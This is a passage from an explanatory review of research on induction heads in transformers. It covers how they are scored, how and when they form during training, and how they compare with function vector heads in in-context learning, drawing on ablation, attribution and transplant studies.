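score = (1/n) Σ Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₙ₊₁, with *i* running from n + 1 to 2n

In the sequence A B C A B, where *n* is 3, the score uses the entries A₄,₂ and A₅,₃. A perfect induction head scores 1. When 25 tokens are shown twice, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores less than 0.03. Heads in real models fall along a continuum, but Olsson and colleagues found a clear subset that scored far above chance. They also used the score to track heads during training, when induction heads form within a short period. A high score shows that a head has the behaviour but not which circuit produces it, so it is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the two-layer analysis.

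### What the exact analysis leaves out

MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the framework explains little about them. Researchers cannot multiply the weights through an MLP, because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices. A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers between those matrices. In a one-layer model, researchers can still calculate how much each token excites a neuron, either directly or through a given head, and how much the neuron raises each logit. But this is useful only if the neuron stands for something recognisable, and Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding such neurons. They expected attention-only analysis to account for less than a third of the parameters, because many heads also exchange information with MLPs.

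Depth is another obstacle. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, which gives about 42 million possible pairs of heads in different layers, and there are even more longer chains. Layer normalisation also makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers, because its scaling factor varies.

Even a correct list of weights can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) splits a one-layer transformer into the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, internal features and logits. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are components to connect, so the components' directions overlap. As a result, two components that never occur together in real text can have a large weight between them, which looks like part of a circuit but does nothing useful. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen many such unused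 connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Tracing only the components that are active on a particular prompt partly solves this problem and produces an attribution graph.

### Neurons or features spread over many neurons

To extend circuits to MLPs, researchers need to decide what the parts of a circuit are. Neurons seem a natural choice because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas one could rotate the dimensions of the residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the outputs. However, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

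The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, is superposition. In this account, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading each concept over many neurons as a direction, or feature. To recover the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons for all its features, and sparse autoencoders can find sensible features where there is no superposition.

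Several studies in 2026 gave new reasons to analyze models in terms of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and traced circuits directly through neurons. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, which Cammarata had helped produce.

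In the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started estimated in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, and Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference. In Cammarata's view, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated meanings respond to related meanings that grew out of one another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little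 more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of top models.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLPs into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

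The sparsity result looks less favourable across a range of models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The original test had also left one always-on expert untouched. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

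Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always the same vector, scaled by the neuron's activation. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it promoted "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, though most represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that selected neurons could steer a model about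 as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

These results make neurons a reasonable place to start when a circuit runs through MLPs, but researchers still have to work out how the readable neurons connect to the rest of the circuit. The dispute largely doesn't affect the induction circuit, because its minimal form consists of two attention heads. Researchers have not taken apart any large model as completely as the two-layer one, and some are now putting less effort into trying. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to decompose whole models into understandable components, has moved much of its effort to safety problems that need answers within 18 months.

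## How induction heads form during training

Language models start without induction heads, and most acquire them within a short period early in training. Olsson and colleagues followed this process in 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, and six were full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, the researchers scored the attention heads for prefix matching and measured how much context improved the model's predictions.

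Olsson and colleagues scored in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that uses the text so far predicts later tokens better, so the score is negative, and its size measures how much the extra 450 tokens help. That size was less than 0.15 early in training, grew to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, a typical correct token at position 500 then got about 1.5 times the probability of one at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, a period Olsson and colleagues call the phase change. In large models it came only 1–2% of the way through training. One-layer models showed neither the growth in the score nor the formation of induction heads.

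The phase change also left a bump in the overall loss, which otherwise fell along a steadily flattening curve. The loss is averaged over many thousands of tokens, so learning a skill that helps with few of them, such as arithmetic, would hardly affect it. Whatever caused the bump must have changed a large share of the model's predictions. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one model got much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier cases of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". Copying from earlier text would produce both changes.

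The final score was about 0.4 in both a two-layer model and the model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so the score leaves out much of what improves with size.

### Six arguments that induction heads cause the improvement

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, and rated the strength of each for different kinds of model. The table shows their ratings for the claim that the heads account for most in-context learning.

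| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating the heads removes in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility only |
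| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in every measurement | – | – | Analogy only |

The training schedule did not seem to cause the coincidence in timing, since no planned change in the learning rate or other settings fell within the window. Small models trained only on books went through the same change. However, the researchers trained each model only once, and all models trained on the same dataset read it in the same order. They also saved the full-scale models only each time the number of training steps doubled, so the exact shape of those models' curves is uncertain.

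To go beyond coincidence, they changed the architecture so that an induction head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In these "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of the keys at two neighbouring positions:

kⱼ′ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position *j*, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. In the sequence A B C A B, a head with σ(α) near 0 makes the first B's key available at the position of C, so the second B can match that position directly. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. If most of the improvement came from another process that needs two layers, the change should not have helped one-layer models so much. Larger models could still have other mechanisms that small ones lack, which is why the rating is "weak".

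Ablation gave the strongest evidence. The researchers removed heads one at a time from the small models at many checkpoints, more than 50,000 ablations in all. They deleted each head's output to the residual stream but kept later heads' attention patterns fixed, so the test did not measure how previous-token heads contribute by shaping those patterns. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. For most other heads, removal increased in-context learning, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. The researchers did not ablate the full-scale models because ablating every head in a model with ten times as many parameters takes about 20 times as much compute.

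In the model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also matched text that was similar but not identical. When the same text appeared in English, French and German, one head attended to the next word to be translated. Another attended to earlier lines built on the same template. At "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", and on a range of similar problems it gave about 65% of its attention to lines of the right type. These few selected examples make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but they don't show how large that role is.

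The mechanism also gives a reason to expect better predictions later in a text, because a head that looks up what happened last time has more past cases to use as the text gets longer. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how complete this description is by replacing the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference produced by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, matching on one token recovered about 65% and matching on two tokens recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

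The argument from analogy is that every model with more than one layer went through a similar phase change, with similar scores before and after. Olsson and colleagues took particularly seriously the alternative that larger models, because they have more heads, might form other combinations of heads at the same time, and that these might contribute more than the induction heads do.

### What determines when the heads form

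The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens depends on the training setup. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, compared 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. They took six from Pythia, an open model series, and trained the rest themselves. For each model, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the moment when induction heads begin to form.

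Two settings predicted this moment. One is the batch size *B*, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update of its weights. The other is the context size *C*, the length of each sequence in tokens. The number of training tokens *N* at the bend is

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, where T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

The Pythia models used a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, so the two powers are about 78.8 and 18.1. Multiplying the two powers and *T* together gives about 820 million tokens. Each update covers 1,024 × 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million, so the heads should start to form after about 390 updates.

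Model size made no detectable difference to when induction heads form, so the prediction is the same for the smallest and largest Pythia models. Small models acquire these heads as early as large ones do, so the presence of the heads cannot explain why only larger models have some abilities.

When the batch size doubles, induction heads take about 55% more tokens to form but about 23% fewer updates. Each update is more useful with the larger batch, though not twice as useful. Forming the heads in fewer updates did not always produce a better model. With the context size fixed at 1,024 and the same total amount of text, larger batches formed the heads in fewer updates, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64.

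Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and the results changed little across three seeds. But the models' settings vary so widely that, even with this correlation, the formula could still be far off for a single model. Olsson and colleagues used a context size of 8,192 and about a million tokens per update, which implies a batch size of 128. The formula gives about 370 million tokens for these settings, but their small models went through the phase change at 1 to 3 billion. Their context size was four times the largest in the fit, and their learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the formation of the heads. The formula also marks the start of the rise rather than its middle.

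### Repeated text and steady accumulation

Induction heads are useful only if the training text contains repetitions. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens while keeping the batch and context sizes fixed. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply, but the rise began at about the same time. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, ordinary text produced no induction heads. However, Tom Lieberum reports in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues that models easily learned induction on synthetic data with a context of four tokens, so a short context is not an obstacle in itself.

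Aoyama and colleagues then trained 60 models on generated text in which they controlled two quantities. The frequency is the proportion of tokens at which some token A returns after an earlier A B. The reliability is the proportion of those returns that B follows again. They fitted a boundary between the settings that produced induction heads and those that did not:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

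Suppose a token A appeared earlier in the text, followed by B. If 10% of tokens are returns of this kind, where A appears again, B has to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are, B has to follow about 89% of the time. Reliability, meaning how often B follows, matters more than the frequency of returns. Models formed induction heads at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.5, but not at a frequency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1, even though both texts contain the same number of completed repetitions. This makes sense for a copying mechanism, because frequent chances to copy help little if the copy is usually wrong.

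Repetition alone was not enough. The researchers also generated texts in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the imposed repetitions. Even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, models trained on these texts formed no induction heads by the prefix-matching test, although other measures showed partial signs of them.

In ordinary training data, some passages are far more repetitive than others, so a few of them might conceivably trigger the phase change. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such passages in the training data of small Pythia models. They estimated how much a training sample *z* affects one head by using an influence function:

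influence of z = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

The formula estimates how much *f*, a measure of the head's induction behaviour, would change if the sample counted slightly more in training. L(z) is the loss on the sample. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the head's weights increases a quantity fastest. H is a matrix describing how the loss curves as those weights change.

The most influential 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, computer code, database entries, and the meaningless string "Aczg" repeated many times. To check the estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained the models. The heads formed later when they stopped the models from learning from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the data, and sooner when they duplicated those samples. Removing or duplicating the same number of random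 samples had little effect.

The best explanation is that induction builds up steadily as many passages each push the weights a little towards it, with repetitive ones pushing harder. The influential passages did not act as triggers, and were spread evenly through training rather than clustered before the phase change. When Chen and colleagues inserted samples from earlier or later in training between steps 1,400 and 1,500, while the heads were forming, those samples worked just as well. The induction score still rose noticeably when they randomly blocked learning from 95% of the samples in that window. Models with and without the influential samples ended up with similar scores.

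Chen and colleagues also used these changes to test the link between induction heads and in-context learning. The in-context learning score got worse when they delayed the heads' formation and improved when they made it happen earlier. This is more direct evidence than the original observation that the two appeared at the same time, and it comes from models with MLPs trained on ordinary text. But the largest model had only 160 million parameters. Repetitive data could also teach a model other ways of using its context, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden factors.

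### Why a steady push produces a sudden change

If the data steadily favour induction, the suddenness must come from how the model learns. One explanation is that the circuit needs several parts to work together. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies this in two-layer transformers on a small image task. Each sequence contained two labelled handwritten characters, then a third of the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so memorising them did not help.

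At first the models reached 50% accuracy and stayed there. Guessing among all five possible labels would give 20%, so the models had learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt, but not which one was correct. Then accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as the induction heads formed.

Researchers had mostly studied training by examining saved checkpoints, which shows correlations but not causes. Singh and colleagues instead fixed selected internal values throughout training, a method they call clamping, to study one part of the circuit at a time. They identified three sub-circuits that developed smoothly and whose interaction may produce the jump. One copies the label to the output. Earlier work had usually treated this step as easy and focused on how the model finds the right label.

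A circuit's effect can grow suddenly even when each of its parts strengthens smoothly, if the strengths of the parts multiply. Token probabilities multiply in the same way under exact match. Suppose the circuit's effect is the product of the strengths of its three parts. When each part is at 30% of its full strength, the circuit has about 3% of its full effect, and when each is at 80%, it has 51%. Here the multiplication happens inside the model, so changing the metric would not remove the jump.

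Singh and colleagues also found more induction heads than the task required. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1%, and a model with only that head in its second layer still scored 98%. When they trained models with a single second-layer head from the start, each of the eight heads could learn the task, but more slowly. Extra heads therefore speed up formation even when the finished model does not need them. Because of this redundancy, the single-head ablations described above may understate what each head contributes.

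Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out mathematically which part of an induction head forms first. Their model is a simplified two-layer transformer that reads *N* pairs of items and labels, then gives the label of one item. They proved that training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each update uses the whole data distribution, and that the data have no preferred direction in the vector space.

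In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together these three make up an induction head. α controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, which is the previous-token step. β controls how strongly the query attends to the label whose item matches it, and γ controls how strongly the model outputs the label it attends to. When only these three could change, the head formed slightly faster than when all 19 could.

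With a few more assumptions, they proved that the three numbers always grow in the order γ, β, α. Before training, attention spreads over the whole context and returns an average that contains a little of the correct label. Outputting this average is better than outputting nothing, so γ grows first, in a time proportional to *N*. Once the output works, better attention in the second layer starts to improve it. But the untrained first layer connects each label to its item only weakly, so β grows slowly, and the total time is proportional to *N*². The first layer then receives a strong training signal, so α grows quickly. The previous-token step therefore forms last, even though it runs first in the finished circuit. Doubling the number of pairs doubles the time for γ and quadruples the time for the whole circuit.

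The 50% plateau in the image task looks like the stage at which only γ has grown, since a model that averages two labels cannot tell which is right. The theory seems to conflict with the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, in which longer contexts reduce the number of updates needed, but the two describe different tasks. In the theory's task, a longer context adds wrong labels to search through, while the model still learns from only one answer per sequence. In ordinary text, a longer context also provides more repetitions and more tokens to learn from at each update. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweigh the harder search in their models.

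Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, give a different explanation, in which a single part of the circuit can change abruptly on its own. They studied a one-layer model that has to output the previous token at each position, as the first half of the induction circuit does. Their Bayesian theory starts from the probability of each attention pattern under random weights, then favours the patterns that fit the training data. The best pattern minimises the sum of two penalties, one for being improbable and one for fitting the data badly.

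The head can attend equally to every position, which is probable under random weights but gives poor predictions, or only to the previous token, which fits the data but is very improbable under random weights. As the number of training sequences grows, fit matters more. With ordinary softmax attention, each pattern sits at its own minimum of the function being minimized, with a barrier between them. At about 300 sequences in the main example, the second minimum became deeper than the first, so the best solution jumped to the previous-token pattern. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water. The number of sequences needed grows roughly as *L* (ln *L*)², where *L* is the sequence length.

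Linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax step, gave a different result. The model first learned to attend equally to all positions, in a continuous (second-order) transition, and then gradually shifted its attention to the previous token. Networks trained in the usual way closely followed the theory for both kinds of attention. So for the same task, the softmax step determines whether the copying pattern appears suddenly or gradually.

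Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition happens without advance warning, which would make some abilities impossible to predict by monitoring. But they compared separate models trained on different amounts of data rather than following one model through training. Within a single run, the weights change in small steps and must pass through intermediate states. Muşat and colleagues' theory also uses softmax attention, and its α, β and γ grow continuously, with γ well ahead of the others. Measuring γ would therefore show the circuit starting to form long before the model could reliably pick the right label.

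## What induction heads explain in larger models

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model completes it with "Cairo". An induction head cannot produce this answer by copying, because "Cairo" doesn't occur in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues nevertheless proposed that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in large models, though they ablated heads only in small ones. Later work on larger models found a second kind of attention head that matters more for tasks like this.

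### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for the parts of a model that represent the task shown in the examples. They mainly studied GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. One task was to give a word's opposite.

They first ran the model on many prompts that list words with their opposites and end with a new word. At the last token they recorded each head's output, and averaged it over the prompts. Then they shuffled the answers within each prompt, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its saved average, and measured how much this helped:

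effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, without the replacement)

This is activation patching in the denoising direction. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over many tasks and kept the ten heads with the largest averages. The function vector for opposites is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs on the opposites prompts. The same ten heads give a different vector for each task.

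They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. With no examples in the prompt, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. These figures count only questions that the model gets right when it has ten proper examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x', means", the vector for opposites raised the share of completions that contained the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55.2%.

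The vector is the same for every word, so it doesn't contain the answer. It must set off a computation in later layers that finds the opposite of the particular word. Adding the vector in the late layers, where little computation remains, had much less effect, which fits this explanation.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a way to find such heads in GPT-J without patching, so they are less likely to be an artefact of the search. The ten heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But some of them do not show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens, so the two kinds of head might be different.

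### Removing each kind of head separately

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function vector score, and defined each group as the top 2% of heads on its score. In seven of the models, no head belonged to both groups. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, the heads in each group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score. An experiment that removes the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry information about the task.

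To avoid the overlap between induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and left the top 2% of induction heads in place when they removed function vector heads. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

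Without this precaution, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. With it, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random ones, while removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew. Earlier ablations probably overstated the importance of induction heads because some of the heads they removed did both jobs.

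How a model is built also affects this balance. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablations on three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design: an ordinary transformer, one grown during training by duplicating its own layers, and one that ran a block of eight layers twice. Function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in all three, but the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary one did.

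### Late-token loss and few-shot accuracy

These findings seem to contradict the earlier ones because the two projects measured different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, the result reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models got larger.

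Copying is a large part of predicting ordinary text. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. When they recalculated the measure of in-context learning using only positions where copying could not give the right token, the sudden improvement during training disappeared. The improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed was therefore mostly in copying.

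Kapl and colleagues found a matching pattern within a text. The damage from removing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position.

### Recognising a task and learning it

Few-shot accuracy depends on two abilities. To label a film review, a model must recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and work out which fits this review. Researchers call the first ability task recognition and the second task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each, mainly in Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

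Let *a* be a head's output and w_y the vector that the unembedding uses for label *y*, so that the head adds a · w_y to that label's logit. P projects *a* onto the space spanned by the labels' vectors. The two scores are

task recognition = ‖Pa‖

task learning = average over wrong labels y′ of a · (w_correct − w_y′), divided by ‖Pa‖

Suppose the vectors for the two labels are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the first label is correct. A head that writes (3, 3, 0) scores about 4.2 for recognition but 0 for learning, because it promotes both labels equally. A head that writes (1, −1, 0) scores only about 1.4 for recognition, but it also scores about 1.4 for learning, because it promotes the correct label and suppresses the wrong one.

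Yang and colleagues then removed the top 3% of each kind of head and averaged the results over seven classification datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were allowed labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, but the model still mostly answered with an allowed label. In another test, they scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn about how texts match labels. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads still hurt performance badly.

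Induction heads overlapped mainly with the recognition heads, and removing them also stopped the model from answering with an allowed label. This seems to conflict with the small effect that Yin and Steinhardt found. But Yang and colleagues did not report excluding heads that also act as function vector heads, and the prompts in their datasets usually contain the right label already, so copying is useful in a way that it isn't for "Cairo".

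Which heads' outputs could replace the examples also depended on the kind of task. Adding the recognition heads' outputs to a prompt without examples restored classification to few-shot accuracy. For writing a positive or negative film review, the learning heads' outputs helped more.

### When other parts of the model compensate

Other parts of a model can compensate for a removed head, as they did in GPT-2 Small. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text. They calculated how much each head's output directly adds to the logit of the correct next token. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 when they replace its output, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

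Many heads in the later layers of several models showed such self-repair, but it was erratic. For some tokens the model recovered almost none of the lost effect, and for others it overcorrected and did better without the head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) had described the same behavior in whole layers, with one attention layer compensating when another was removed.

Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from backup. Before a model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything else in the stream ends up slightly larger. If the correct token's logit is 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the rescaling adds about 0.3 to the logit, which would explain all of the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this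 effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Induction heads have many backups. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing a model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain from copying, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a community of 443 connected heads eliminated 97.1% of the gain, while removing 443 of the other heads eliminated only 2.9%. But that community makes up 43% of the model's heads, so the result shows little about what any one of them does.

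Compensation by the rest of the model probably doesn't fully explain Yin and Steinhardt's result. They removed up to a fifth of all heads, and this made the model worse at predicting late tokens, so the rest of the model had not fully replaced the missing heads. But their precaution left in place the heads that serve both functions, and these may have compensated for the missing induction heads on few-shot tasks.

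Ablations can also mislead when the code doesn't isolate the head being tested. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that a natural way to write the code zeroes part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. The paper recommends checking for this error, using a score that has room to fall, and comparing the results with those for matched control heads on data not used to choose the heads.

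### Training with less copying, or more

Induction heads might matter little in a finished model but still have been necessary earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt followed heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function vector scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction.

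One explanation is that induction is a step toward the more complex function vector mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, which fits this explanation, but some function vector heads never behaved like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt also considered whether function vector heads combine induction with another function, so that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. The main evidence against this is that removing function vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces performance.

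Şahin and colleagues tested the stepping-stone idea by training a 1-billion-parameter model with most of the training signal for copying removed. They excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could predict. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in an ordinary model, and the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

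On 34 few-shot tasks like the one with capitals, the model trained without copying still averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When the researchers prevented the right answer from appearing among the examples by chance, as it had in some tasks, the model trained without copying did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function vector heads still formed and still mattered. So this kind of few-shot learning doesn't require the sudden appearance of many induction heads. A weaker form of induction could still help, since some prefix matching remained. Both models also did poorly on several tasks, such as translation, where they scored about 4% and 6%.

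Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed repeated random sequences into the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, but few-shot results on standard benchmarks hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks from Todd and colleagues. It also depended more on its induction heads, since removing the strongest ones lowered its score on those tasks by 19.5%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained with repeated sequences. Sabry and Belz suggest that the added training on repetition produced redundant heads that serve as backups. They compared induction heads only with random heads, so some of the loss may come from heads that also carry task information.

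### Transplanted circuits and built-in copying

A transplant avoids the problem of compensation because it adds a circuit to a model that has no other circuits yet. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a "donor" model with 127 million parameters on 100 million words of English. They kept its inner layers, replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, and trained it on different English text. After 30 million words, it predicted text clearly better than a model trained from random weights.

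To find the source of this advantage, they copied selected parts of the donor into a random model and, in a separate test, reset the same parts of the donor to random values. The six circuit heads in the table are two previous-token heads and four induction heads.

| Parts of the donor | Share of the advantage when only these parts are copied | Share left when only these parts are reset |
|---|---|---|
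| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| Six circuit heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |

The circuit heads do little without the first layer because the first layer's MLP writes a constant vector at every position, which the previous-token heads use to attend by position alone. Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand, using measurements of the donor but none of its weights. The hand-built circuit gave 102% of the donor's advantage, so the benefit came from what the circuit does rather than from any knowledge of English stored in the donor's weights.

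The advantage, measured in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), faded during training. After 10 million words, perplexity was 45% lower with the best English donor than with a random start. After 300 million words it was only about 1% lower, because the randomly started model had long since formed its own induction heads. The experiment shows that an induction circuit causes better prediction early in training, but the researchers did not test few-shot tasks.

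Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models another way to copy. They added a component beside the output layer that points to earlier positions and predicts the tokens found there. The final prediction mixes two sets of probabilities:

p = (1 − λ) p_ordinary + λ p_copy

The model calculates λ, the weight on copying, separately at each position. In tests with 64 random tokens shown twice, copy-paste models with 1.7 billion parameters had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. With 1,024 random tokens shown twice, an ordinary model with full attention did worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary, while the copy-paste version was almost perfect. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies. Ordinary transformers seem to need so many partly because they have no more direct way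 to copy.

The copy-paste models also got better at predicting tokens they did not copy. Godey and Artzi attribute most of the improvement to the new component's effect on training. An ordinary output layer loses over 99% of the training signal (measured by the size of the gradient) before it reaches the rest of the model, and the new component gives the signal a second route. When they blocked that route but kept the component, most of the benefit disappeared.

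## In-context learning as regression and gradient descent

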